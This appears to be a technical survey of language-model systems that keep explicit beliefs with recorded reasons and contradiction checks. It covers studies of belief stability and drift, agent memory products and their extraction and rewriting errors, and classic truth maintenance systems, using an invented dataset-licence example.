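# Language-model systems with explicit beliefs, recorded reasons and contradiction detection

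## Plain text generation and what an explicit belief system adds

A language-model system with explicit beliefs keeps a record, outside the language model, of the statements it treats as true and the reasons for each. Programs check the record for statements that cannot all be true, and a set procedure updates it when new information comes in. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, programs that record reasons and work out which conclusions are still supported when a reason is withdrawn. *BeliefBank* (2021) later added a memory of beliefs to a pre-trained language model. Such a record matters most in long tasks, where a system may act for days on something it accepted at the start that has since turned out to be false.

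### How a plain model produces text

A language model is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training on text. Given some text, the function returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. This probability is written p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ), where x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far, xₜ₊₁ is the next token, and θ stands for the weights, which ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Models that reason at length before answering use the same loop, since their reasoning is also generated text. This loop, called plain generation in this report, doesn't keep a list of what the system holds true.

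A plain model can therefore hold anything like a belief in its weights or in its context window. The weights store what the model learned in training, for instance that Paris is the capital of France. The context window is the text the model can read at once when it produces an answer, and it contains input from the user and tools as well as the model's own earlier output. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tests a model on a choice that may be recorded in neither place. The model sees a set of numbers, secretly picks one, and answers a guesser's questions about it. A separate verifier checks the answers for contradictions, such as one answer implying that the number is below five and a later one implying that it is above five. If the model never wrote its choice down, little keeps that choice fixed, because the model computes each reply afresh from the weights and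 the visible text.

One can measure how much the context contributes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. The weights and the question stayed the same, but about half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model happened to have generated beforehand.

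What a model learned in training can also conflict with its context. *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 models of 1 to 30 billion parameters (individual weights) on world-knowledge questions paired with beliefs that someone expresses in the context. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to be less influenced by the context. Even when a model accepts a new fact from its context, it may not update related beliefs. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui built a benchmark for this in *文脈内知識は LLMの信念体系に整合的に統合されるか？* (roughly, "Is in-context knowledge coherently integrated into LLMs' belief systems?"), and their results suggest that current models do not integrate new facts coherently.

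### What counts as a belief

The usual working definition of belief is weak. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. They say "belief" rather than "knowledge" because the model may be wrong. This definition is useful because a program can apply it in one query, but a model can satisfy it by accident, saying yes to one wording and no to the next. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a somewhat stronger definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which requires the model to consistently output the statement, or text that agrees with it, whenever someone asks directly. The strict version also requires the model to accept paraphrases of the statement and whatever the statement implies, and to act as if it were true.

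Early models met the thin standard but did badly on the strict one. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tested models of about 100 million parameters, which is very small by present standards. The models gave the same answer to two paraphrases of a question 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and 25.8% on another. When a model rightly accepted a statement such as "a viper is a vertebrate", it was also right about a consequence, such as "a viper has a brain", in 85.6% of cases. The models did much worse at the reverse inference. A model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that it is a vertebrate, but the models followed this rule only 16.5% of the time. Hase and colleagues concluded that such models have belief-like qualities only to a limited extent, but kept the word "belief" because they held that belief comes in degrees.

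That verdict has aged. Smolin and Wilder put 16 different requests to each model about each of 500 cases, in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf (whose players must work out who is secretly the werewolf), and forecasts of social-science experiments. One request was for a numerical probability and two were for graded judgments. The other thirteen called for yes-or-no decisions, some of them in the form of bets. The two researchers then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stands for the degree of belief and drives all sixteen outputs. For a yes-or-no decision j the formula is

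logit P(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where aⱼ = 1 means that the model takes the action, logit is the logarithm of the odds, and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants fitted for that decision. The condition on βⱼ means that more belief always makes the action more likely. If one number inferred from some of the answers predicts the rest, talk of belief is doing useful work.

In the most capable models, the inferred number put held-out answers in the right order with a score of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Weaker models scored far lower. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This supports filling a belief store by asking the model, though the experiment covers only single decisions about a yes-or-no unknown. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) adds supporting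 evidence from inside the models. It reports internal signals that track truth strongly in large models, and changing those signals changed what the models did, but the signals were only moderately coherent.

### How well the beliefs last

A belief that is coherent at one moment may not last. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. In some runs, two models debated moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns, or one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other about them. In others, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them on the web, and the questions concerned political issues such as gun control. The team also set tasks in which choosing one tool or action over another implied a stance,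 to compare models' stated beliefs with their actions.

| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 23.3% |
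| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 25.6% |

The figures give the percentage of positions that shifted. Persuading GPT-5 with relevant facts shifted even more of its positions (72.7%), whereas its own web research changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour considerably more often than its stated opinion, so a monitor that only asked for opinions would have missed many of the changes.

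These percentages probably overstate how easily a model's ordinary opinions change, since the debates used questions on which models tend to disagree, and the team picked safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused. Changing one's mind about a moral dilemma after hearing arguments is also not obviously a fault. A smaller result is more troubling. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of 30 comparisons after reading conservative texts. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences closest in topic to each question, up to 200 of them, the rate stayed between 83% and 90%. The changes do not seem to have come from a particular passage that anyone could point to as the reason.

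Misleading context can also change a model's answers to plain factual questions. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that an open model, Qwen3-30B, had answered correctly in all thirty tries. After they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, six other AI agents give the same wrong name for a past vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, and the model agrees with them. Knowing related facts gave the model some protection. In a milder test, it lost 17.6% of its accuracy on questions where it knew the related facts best and 28.8% where it knew them worst.

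A model may contradict itself because it dropped a belief or because it could not solve the problem, and these causes are hard to tell apart. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, ACL 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. No choice can count as a mistake, so the test checks only whether the model's beliefs stay consistent after the text grows longer. Larger size alone did not improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the models with that training also made more logical errors, so staying with a belief and reasoning correctly from it appear to be partly separate skills.

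*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models revise beliefs when the evidence requires it and keep them otherwise, using puzzles where a program can compute the right answer at every turn. In one puzzle, the model sees triples of numbers, each marked yes or no according to a hidden rule, and must list the candidate rules that the evidence still allows. With irrelevant remarks mixed in, GPT-5.2 made errors in 20.0% of 135 examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31.9% and Qwen3.5-Plus in 46.7%. A further test corrected an earlier piece of evidence, which should bring some discarded rules back. The small model Qwen3.5-9B got 60% of these corrections wrong in at least one of three runs. Explicit instructions to track the evidence raised this to 69%, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the same kind of puzzle lowered it to 8%. Training the model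 is therefore a serious alternative to building an explicit belief store around it, at least in small closed worlds where a program can score every answer.

### What the explicit system adds

An explicit belief system adds four parts to the model. A belief store holds statements outside the model's weights, in a form that programs and people can inspect and change. Each belief has a justification, which records its source or the beliefs the system derived it from. A conflict check searches for sets of beliefs that cannot all be true. A revision procedure determines which belief to change and which conclusions must change with it.

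Kassner and colleagues built REFLEX, a system with a version of all four. In their illustration, a model that answers each question separately accepts both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do. REFLEX asks the model for reasons behind each answer, asks whether it believes those reasons, links everything into a graph, and changes true-or-false labels to reduce the conflicts as far as it can. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points with no loss of overall accuracy. REFLEX builds a new graph for every question, so it does nothing about drift over a long task. Preventing that requires a store that persists, but a persistent store isn't enough by itself, because the model that reads it still generates text from its weights and context and may be influenced by everything else in the context window. It is also disputed whether the entries are the model's own beliefs in any deeper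 sense.

The phrase "belief state" has two other meanings that are easily confused with the contents of such a store. In planning under uncertainty, it means a probability distribution over the situations the world might be in. A robot that cannot tell which of two rooms it occupies might assign them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then update both after each observation. Those probabilities must add up to one and usually come without reasons, whereas a store holds many separate statements, each with its own confidence and justification. In research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, "belief state" means someone else's beliefs. Xu, Xu and colleagues distinguish the question of what Bob thinks is in the box from the question of what the model itself should believe now. A store may contain the statement "Bob thinks the box is empty", which can be true even when the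 box is full.

### An invented example: the dataset licence

The following case is invented. An assistant that helps a company release software holds five beliefs:

1. The company may use dataset D commercially (confidence 0.9).
2. Model M's only training data was D.
3. The company may sell M. This follows from the first two beliefs.
4. The app passed its security review.
5. The company may launch the app, which contains M. This follows from the permission to sell M and the passed review.

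Then a notice arrives that D's owner has withdrawn commercial permission, and the assistant gives the notice a confidence of 0.8. In this simplified example, a withdrawal also covers models trained earlier; real licences often differ on this.

The notice mentions neither M nor the app, so this is an implicit conflict, in which new information makes an old belief untenable without mentioning or denying it. Under plain generation, the old statements and the notice are just text, which may no longer be in the context window, and the model must make the connection every time somebody asks about the launch. With recorded justifications, a program can follow the links from the licence to the sale of M and then to the launch, and leave the security review unchanged because nothing about it depended on D.

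The assistant should not keep the old permission merely because 0.9 is more than 0.8. Both records may be right, the first about last month and the second about today. In that case the assistant needs an update, which changes a belief because the world has changed, rather than a revision, which corrects an earlier error. Its old confidence that the owner once gave permission is then very little evidence of whether the owner has since withdrawn it.

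## Choosing what to store as one belief

How easily the assistant can update its store after the notice about dataset D depends on how it divided its beliefs into entries. A useful entry is small enough that a program can change it without changing anything else. If the store had held "D has a licence, so we can sell M and launch the app" as one entry, the notice would have made part of it false, and a program could only have kept or dropped the whole entry. But Orogat (2026) points out in *Is Agent Memory a Database?* that very small entries scatter related facts, so a query has to gather them again and may miss some.

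### Four forms for the same belief

The table adds dates to the invented example. The owner gave permission on 3 February and withdrew it on 1 March, and the assistant read the notice on 10 March.

| Form | Before the notice | After the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sentence | "The company may use D commercially": true, 0.9 | The same sentence: false, 0.82 |
| Distribution over one attribute | Commercial use of D: allowed 0.9, forbidden 0.1 | Allowed 0.18, forbidden 0.82 |
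| Graph | Company → may use commercially → D; M → trained on → D; app → contains → M | The first link gets an end date, 1 March; the others stay as they were |
| Chain of revisions | Revision 1, "may use D commercially", carries the tag "current" | Revision 2, "may not use D commercially", carries the tag; revision 1 remains |

The 0.82 comes from assuming a 0.8 chance that the notice is right. Permission still holds only if the notice is wrong and the old belief was right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

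BeliefBank stored each belief as a labelled sentence with a weight. A language model can read and write such sentences directly, and they can express any claim that English can. *PreCoMem* (2026), a memory for long conversations, also gives its beliefs weights, and it labels its own low-confidence guesses "hypothesis" so that they aren't mistaken for things the user said. But a program can't easily tell when two sentences concern the same matter, so it may store "D's owner has ended commercial use" beside the old permission and mark both true.

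A distribution prevents that, because more probability for "forbidden" leaves less for "allowed". It also lets a system hold several possibilities open when the evidence is partial, which is the purpose of *Belief Memory* (2026). Someone must first decide what the attribute is and which values it can take, and for open-ended matters a complete list is hard to draw up. The numbers also carry no dates. Suppose a program applies Bayes' rule to the notice, as *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) does with new observations, and treats the notice as a report that is right 80% of the time about an unchanging fact. The probability of "forbidden" becomes

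(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31,

and the assistant goes on believing that it has permission. The arithmetic suits a second opinion on a fixed fact and goes wrong for a withdrawal.

In a graph, a program can start at D and follow the links to M and the app, which it can't do with sentences or distributions alone. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nodes that preserve the original text, nodes that hold single extracted facts, and nodes that summarise many observations. Keeping the original text takes more storage, but compact facts and summaries can pass on extraction errors. An ordinary link joins only two nodes, so a condition such as "as long as the company credits the owner" has to be stored separately.

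Graphs lose wording as well. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti, Zep's open-source graph memory, on 385 adversarial cases. Graphiti did best on facts with time limits, where it passed 24% of cases. Stores that kept the raw text scored 82–100% in most categories. Part of the gap arises because the test checks for original phrasing, which a graph rewrites. On compound facts, Graphiti passed 1 case in 40, but the text store used for comparison passed none.

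A chain of revisions keeps every earlier version of a belief, so people can see old versions and restore one after a mistake. Kumiho, the system in Park (2026), *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, stores beliefs this way. The chain keeps growing, and a program still has to recognise when a new statement belongs to an existing chain. The forms combine well, and storing the licence belief as a readable sentence attached to a graph link, with a confidence and a chain of older versions, would keep most of their advantages.

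### When a belief was true and when the system learned it

The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) separates valid time, when something holds in the world, from transaction time (here called record time), when the system records it. Suppose the company sold a copy of M on 5 March. The valid times show that it had no permission that day, but the assistant had no reason to object, because until 10 March its store held only the permission. A store that had overwritten the permission could not show why the assistant did not object, and one with only record dates would wrongly suggest that the sale was allowed. *Time and Space* (2026) observes of an early agent memory that a timestamp on a memory does not give the period during which a fact was valid.

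Zep keeps four timestamps for each fact: when it became valid, when it stopped being valid, when Zep created the record and when Zep marked it as invalidated (*Facts*, Zep documentation). These let Zep correctly answer where a user lived in February, the example in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), even after the user has moved. But Zep has to infer the valid times from text. If a message sent on 15 May states that Bob started at Acme a week ago, Zep infers that he started on 8 May. If the message states only that "Bob works at Acme", Zep uses 15 May, even if he has worked there for years. Zep would likewise treat an undated notice received on 10 March as valid from that day, which would make the sale of 5 March look permitted.

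Two timelines also let a store distinguish an update from a revision. The withdrawal is an update, which ends the permission's valid period on 1 March. If the company found instead that it had misread the licence and never had permission, the store should remove the valid period, but the record times would still show that the assistant once believed the company had permission. Nguyen and colleagues add a case in which two statements seem to conflict but hold in different contexts, so neither needs replacing. For example, a licence might allow commercial use in one country and forbid it in another. A rule that always favours the newest record would treat all these cases the same way.

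MemStrata, the system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), replaces outdated facts using a simple rule. It reduces a suitable sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, then looks for an active record with the same subject and relation. If the object differs, the program ends the old record's valid period and links that record to the new one. The program doesn't use a model to judge the conflict, so the outcome is predictable. The method only works when the relation has one value at a time and both sentences are reduced to the same subject and relation. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes two other systems that keep old facts. APEX-MEM only appends records and works out the current state when queried, while TOKI keeps overridden facts in audit records.

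### Errors in turning text into entries

All these forms depend on extraction, in which a language model reads a conversation or document and writes the entries. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of several memory systems on long, generated conversations for 20 simulated users. The team marked about 15,000 facts that a memory should record. On the shorter version of the test, MemOS captured 74% of these facts, and the other systems whose entries the team could inspect captured between 15% and 43%. Accuracy over all the entries the systems wrote ranged from 32% to 62%. When a fact later changed, Mem0 missed 74% of the changes, Zep 52% and MemOS 37%, largely because a system can't update a fact it never recorded. The test predates Mem0's 2026 redesign, so the Mem0 figures describe an older version.

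In one example from *HaluMem*, the assistant says that Linda and Mark supported the user. The user thanks it and speaks of Linda and Joseph, but the memory system still stores Mark as a supporter. Chen and colleagues planted many false remarks like this one, which the user never confirmed. MemOS captured the most facts but ignored only 45% of these remarks, while Memobase captured the fewest facts and ignored 81%.

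Qualifiers can also disappear when an agent stores a statement. In an example from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a person tells an agent that someone said Alice was promoted that morning, and the memory records that Alice became an administrator on 3 August 2026. The record omits that the claim was hearsay and adds a specific role. A stored statement can also lose a condition, a hedge, a date, or the word "not", according to Kwon, who found the problem mostly in conversational hearsay and rarely in business email.

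The rewriting step seems to remove hedges. In tests reported in *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), Mem0 and another memory product, LangMem, turned a hedged remark about Alice's promotion into a flat statement in all ten trials, while a store that saved each message word for word never did. Both products corrected the entry if the same session mentioned that Alice had lost the role. Otherwise, the old promotion stayed in the store and was not marked as out of date.

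A simple remedy is to give the qualifiers their own fields. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote each of 60 claims in two ways, once with labelled fields for claim, source, certainty and date, and once with the same information in brackets after the claim. A model then compressed the notes under a tight word limit. The qualification survived in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 56.1% and 40.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Labels helped, but so many qualifications were still lost that a belief store should keep these fields uncompressed.

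Other errors come from combining true statements. In one history from the test data of *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026), Sharon Brown hopes to found a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. In the resulting memory, she is actively building the academy and the network is supporting that effort. The memory presents a plan as a fact and adds a connection that nobody asserted. Liu and Zhao found that about a fifth of 400 unedited memory entries lacked support in the conversation, even after a search of its earlier parts.

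Having a second model check each entry before it is stored does not reliably solve this. Across three models and several ways of checking, the checkers accepted 59–89% of the unsupported entries. A checker that looks only at the citations will also reject some true beliefs, because nearly half of all entries cited too little evidence, but the earlier conversation supported about 60% of those. Such rejections matter because, in follow-up tests, a missing memory damaged later answers about as badly as a distorted one.

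### What happens when a model keeps rewriting its memory

Many systems also have a model periodically merge and reword old entries. Liu and Zhao tracked entries as the model Gemma-4-31B repeatedly rewrote them. By the fourth round, the share with altered timing had risen from 8.4% to 69.7%, and the share with altered certainty, such as a plan reworded as something that had happened, had risen from 15.8% to 78.1%. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so these figures don't prove that the rewriting caused the changes.

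Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, isolated the rewriting. They studied agents that turn records of past tasks into written lessons and revise the lessons as new records arrive. The cleanest test used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, which ask for the rule behind a few example grids, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The team supplied the correct solutions at every step, so no bad experience could enter the memory. When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle after 10 and even 50 rounds. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the body 54% is the accuracy.)

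Choosing puzzles because the model had already solved them inflates its starting score, so a repetition with ten runs on 33 puzzles gives a fairer estimate of the loss in accuracy. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after the first pass of memory updates and 38.5% after the tenth. By then, the model failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs, though it could solve each of them without memory.

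Stronger agents with full control over their own memory showed a similar rise and fall over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it and then fell to 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 28% without memory, peaked at 40% and fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above the 40% it scored without memory.

To find out which part of the process did the damage, Zhang and colleagues fed GPT-5.4 the same material in the same order and changed only what it could see or do:

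| What the model may do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries (the usual method) | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the raw records | 76.6% |

Banning edits and deletions gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old entries gained another 20, so much of the harm apparently came from old mistakes that shaped new entries. Zhang and colleagues call editing in place the most damaging single step, but these figures only partly support that. Even the best lesson-writing method scored below the raw records, because the first summary already loses information. The team found that some lessons mixed different types of puzzle, some had lost the conditions under which they applied, and some fitted only the examples seen so far.

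Summaries still did better in two of seven comparisons on two other benchmarks, where at least one method of writing lessons beat every version of the task logs. The experiments tested lessons about how to do a task, so the percentages don't carry over to facts such as a licence. But the loss of conditions is probably a problem for facts too, because a permission without its conditions or end date is a different belief. The drift that Liu and Zhao saw in factual entries also suggests this.

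Zhang and colleagues advise keeping raw records as evidence, separate from summaries, and summarising selectively instead of after every event. When agents in their puzzle environment could choose, they mostly kept raw records, and they were about twice as accurate as agents forced to summarise. A belief store would follow this advice by saving the owner's notice unchanged in an archive and having the licence belief point to it. If a summary later looks doubtful, a program can rebuild it from the archive without relying on the old summary. But the archive grows without limit, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need abstractions to handle long histories.

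### How current products store and replace facts

Mem0 has moved in this direction. Its older version used one model call to extract facts and another to decide whether to add, update or delete entries. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that overwriting sometimes erased key information, and since April 2026 extraction has only added entries. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both facts stay, and Mem0 relies on its search ranking to put the current one first. The system therefore has to choose correctly between old and new facts every time it reads from memory, instead of once when it writes. In Mem0's own test on a million tokens of text, resolving contradictions was the new version's weakest category. Mem0 also now gives the assistant's statements the same weight as the user's. This preserves useful facts such as a flight booking, but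 it could also give a slip like the one about Mark as much weight as something the user said.

Zep with Graphiti has three layers, which *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes as raw messages, then entities and the facts that link them, then summaries of related groups. Zep links each fact to its source messages. When a user who loved a brand of shoes comes to dislike it, Zep tries to give the old fact an end date instead of deleting it. According to Zep's documentation, the dates for which a fact is marked valid do not establish that it is true.

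A-MEM, a research system, stores structured notes with keywords and tags and links related notes. According to *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), it also updates existing notes when new information arrives. These updates are close to the rewriting that Zhang and colleagues found harmful, so it is a good idea to keep the original notes.

Letta grew out of MemGPT, which moves text between the context window and outside storage. Since February 2026 it has offered memory stored as text files in Git, a version-control tool that keeps older versions. Park, who develops the rival system Kumiho, objects that Git can flag conflicting edits but a person or model must resolve them, and that Git does not show which other files depend on one that has changed.

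### Conditions for a correct store

Orogat makes a similar complaint about Zep, which can close the link for an old deadline without re-examining the meetings planned around it. The paper proposes judging a memory by how its whole state changes over time. Each unit keeps a history of triples (v, t, π), where v is a value, t a timestamp and π its provenance, and a correct memory meets six conditions:

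1. A query returns the most recent value that is not in the archive, and gives older values only on request.
2. Every change obeys the store's written policies, and no revision makes the store return a superseded value as current.
3. When a belief changes, the program re-evaluates the beliefs connected to it by links that carry changes.
4. Forgetting and revision preserve the provenance of everything still reachable.
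5. The active part of the memory stays within a set size, and archived content remains recoverable.
6. Each retrieval makes the retrieved belief harder to forget.

If someone had recorded the link from D to M, the third condition would catch the licence problem. Orogat's prototype, MemState, separates links that carry changes from links that only mark a connection, so a new deadline can trigger a review of the milestones without triggering one of every related topic. The prototype shows that one can build such a system on an existing graph database, but Orogat reports no benchmark results for it.

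Some of the conditions look doubtful. With a single timestamp per value, "most recent" is ambiguous. If it means most recently recorded, an old copy of the licence that turns up on 20 March would restore the permission. The sixth condition protects a false belief as well as a true one if people keep asking about it. The fourth can conflict with privacy law when a person demands that their data be erased, because traces may remain in the provenance of other beliefs, and Orogat leaves that problem open.

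## Recording reasons and withdrawing the conclusions that rested on them

The idea behind Orogat's condition, that a program should re-evaluate whatever depends on a changed belief, is much older than language models. The computer scientist Jon Doyle built a program that did this in the 1970s and described it in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). To choose its actions, a reasoning program has to make assumptions it can't be sure of, and it must be able to withdraw them if they turn out to be wrong.

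### Doyle's truth maintenance system

The truth maintenance system serves a separate program, the reasoner, which draws conclusions and reports each one with its reason. The system then works out which conclusions currently stand. Each statement is a node. At any moment a node is either in, meaning that the system believes it, or out, meaning that the system has no working reason to believe it. A statement that is out may still be true, and its opposite may be out too.

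Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes a justification as a triple (I, O, c). The conclusion c must be in whenever every node on the list I (the inlist) is in and every node on the list O (the outlist) is out. The outlist lets the program make assumptions, which it holds only as long as nothing speaks against them. If both lists are empty, c is a premise. The licence example needs six justifications:

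| Conclusion | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| The owner granted permission on 3 February | – | – |
| M's only training data was D | – | – |
| The app passed its security review | – | – |
| The company may use D commercially | The grant of 3 February | The owner has withdrawn permission |
| The company may sell M | The company may use D commercially; M's only training data was D | – |
| The company may launch the app | The company may sell M; the app passed its review | – |

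At first nothing supports the statement that the owner has withdrawn permission, so it is out and all six conclusions are in. When the notice arrives, the reasoner adds it as a premise, with a justification that leads from the notice to the withdrawal, so the withdrawal goes in. The permission to use D then loses its only justification and goes out, followed by the sale of M and then the launch. The February grant, the training record and the security review stay in. These changes happen without anyone asking about the app. But the labels can only be in or out, so they can't record the assistant's 0.8 confidence in the notice. Before adding the notice, the reasoner must decide whether 0.8 is enough to accept it.

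A node stays in as long as at least one of its justifications holds. If the company also had a separate agreement to sell M that outlasted the licence, the sale and the launch would both stay in. But justifications may not form a circle. Suppose the reasoner had also recorded that the company may sell M because it may launch an app that contains M. Without this rule, the sale and the launch would keep each other in after the licence ended. A language model that writes its own justifications could easily produce such a loop, since each statement sounds like a fair reason for the other.

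Outlists can also allow more than one answer. If a program trusts the supplier's record unless it trusts the auditor's, and the auditor's unless it trusts the supplier's, then either record can be in, but not both. Doyle's program looks for the answer that changes the fewest current beliefs, but the exact search is slow, so it only approximates this.

### Tracing a contradiction back to a culprit

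In the example, the assistant had already recorded that a withdrawal would defeat the permission. Often, though, nobody has foreseen the conflict. Suppose the assistant stores the notice as "commercial use of D is forbidden", with no link to the old permission. Both statements are then in, and the truth maintenance system does nothing, because it does not interpret its nodes. Doyle complains that many descriptions wrongly say it keeps beliefs consistent. The reasoner must detect the conflict and add a node for the contradiction, with the permission and the prohibition as its justification.

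Once the contradiction node is in, the program runs a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking. It follows the justifications back from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it, which are beliefs that are in only because something on an outlist is out. It picks one of these assumptions and adds a justification for a node on its outlist, which makes the assumption go out. Here the permission is the only assumption, so the program adds a justification for "the owner has withdrawn permission", and the sale and the launch go out as before. The new justification stays in the store, so the permission will go out again whenever the prohibition is in. Later systems list incompatible sets of assumptions, called nogoods, and avoid combining the assumptions in a set again.

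Backtracking finds the assumptions behind a contradiction but gives little guidance on which one to withdraw. If the assistant had also treated the notice as an assumption, to be accepted as genuine unless someone showed that it was forged, the program would have had two candidates and might have withdrawn the notice. Doyle (1994) later criticised traditional reason maintenance for choosing revisions arbitrarily. The procedure also never removes a premise. If somebody had entered the permission as a premise, the program would have left the contradiction unresolved. A belief store should therefore treat almost everything it takes from conversations and documents as an assumption, because a later message may overturn it.

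### Keeping rival assumptions side by side

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time. That is awkward when the notice is only probably genuine, since the company's lawyer may want to know what the company could do in either case. Johan de Kleer met the same difficulty in programs that look for faults in electronic circuits, which have to compare several incompatible explanations. De Kleer points out in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) that the only direct way to switch assumptions in a system like Doyle's is to introduce a contradiction, which the program can't remove afterwards.

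De Kleer's system gives every belief a label, which lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which the belief follows. The licence example has four assumptions:

- A: the grant of 3 February is still in force.
- B: the training record of M is complete.
- C: the security review is sound.
- N: the notice is genuine.

The permission then has the label {A}, the sale {A, B} and the launch {A, B, C}. To compute a label, the program takes one set from the label of each belief in a justification and merges them. It does this for every combination of sets, then discards any result that contains a nogood or a smaller result.

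When the notice arrives, the program records {A, N} as a nogood, because the grant can't still be in force if the notice is genuine. To find out whether the company may launch under some set of assumptions, it checks whether that set contains one of the sets in the launch's label. The launch is allowed under A, B and C, the assumptions if the notice is a forgery, but not under B, C and N, the assumptions if it is genuine. The program doesn't retract anything, so both answers stay available at once. If the company then signs a separate agreement to sell M, whose validity is assumption E, the label of the sale becomes {A, B} or {E}, and that of the launch becomes {A, B, C} or {C, E}. The launch is then allowed even if the notice is genuine.

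With this method, n assumptions can form 2ⁿ different sets. De Kleer held that it remains practical with a thousand assumptions, because the program stores only the smallest sets and most contradictions show up in small ones. Deleting a justification is very inefficient, because it may bring back sets that the program had ruled out. He advised attaching an extra assumption to any justification that might need to be withdrawn, then contradicting that assumption to withdraw it. The system is also better suited to finding all the solutions than to finding one. An assistant deciding whether to launch must still choose which assumptions to act on, though it can use the label as a short list of things to check first.

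### Why an agent misses a failure upstream

Both systems depend on a reasoner that supplies every justification in an exact form. A language-model agent gets its information from messages, where a dependency may be one line in a pasted document and its failure may be mentioned only in passing several weeks later. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this situation using an agent that publishes software and other objects to a registry. The agent can call a verification service before it publishes something, but such checks can be slow or expensive, so it remembers earlier verdicts.

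In one simulated history, a library called grouse uses a model called aspen, which is signed with a key called onyx. All three pass verification in the first session. In session 23, the user mentions in passing that the key has been revoked. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. The agent finds its record that grouse passed, which was true when the agent wrote it, and publishes the library. A memory that checks only for contradictions doesn't help much, because one record is about a key and the other is about a library.

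The rule for passing is recursive. At time t, a version v passes if its own verdict stands and everything it directly rests on passes:

passₜ(v) = ownₜ(v) ∧ passₜ(u₁) ∧ … ∧ passₜ(uₖ),

where u₁, …, uₖ are the versions that v uses, links to or is signed with. A failure can therefore lie any number of steps upstream of the object someone wants to publish.

Wang and colleagues argue that no reader, however capable, can solve this problem from a limited window of retrieved records. Imagine two stores that differ only in whether they contain a record that the key was revoked. If a request to publish grouse retrieves the same records from both, and none of them concerns the key, the reader must make the same decision in both cases. It will therefore either publish when the key has been revoked or hold back when it hasn't. The reader can only find out whether the key was revoked by running the check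 again, which the memory was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument is nearly trivial, but it shows that any remedy needs something outside the window to change either the verdict the reader sees or the choice of records in the window.

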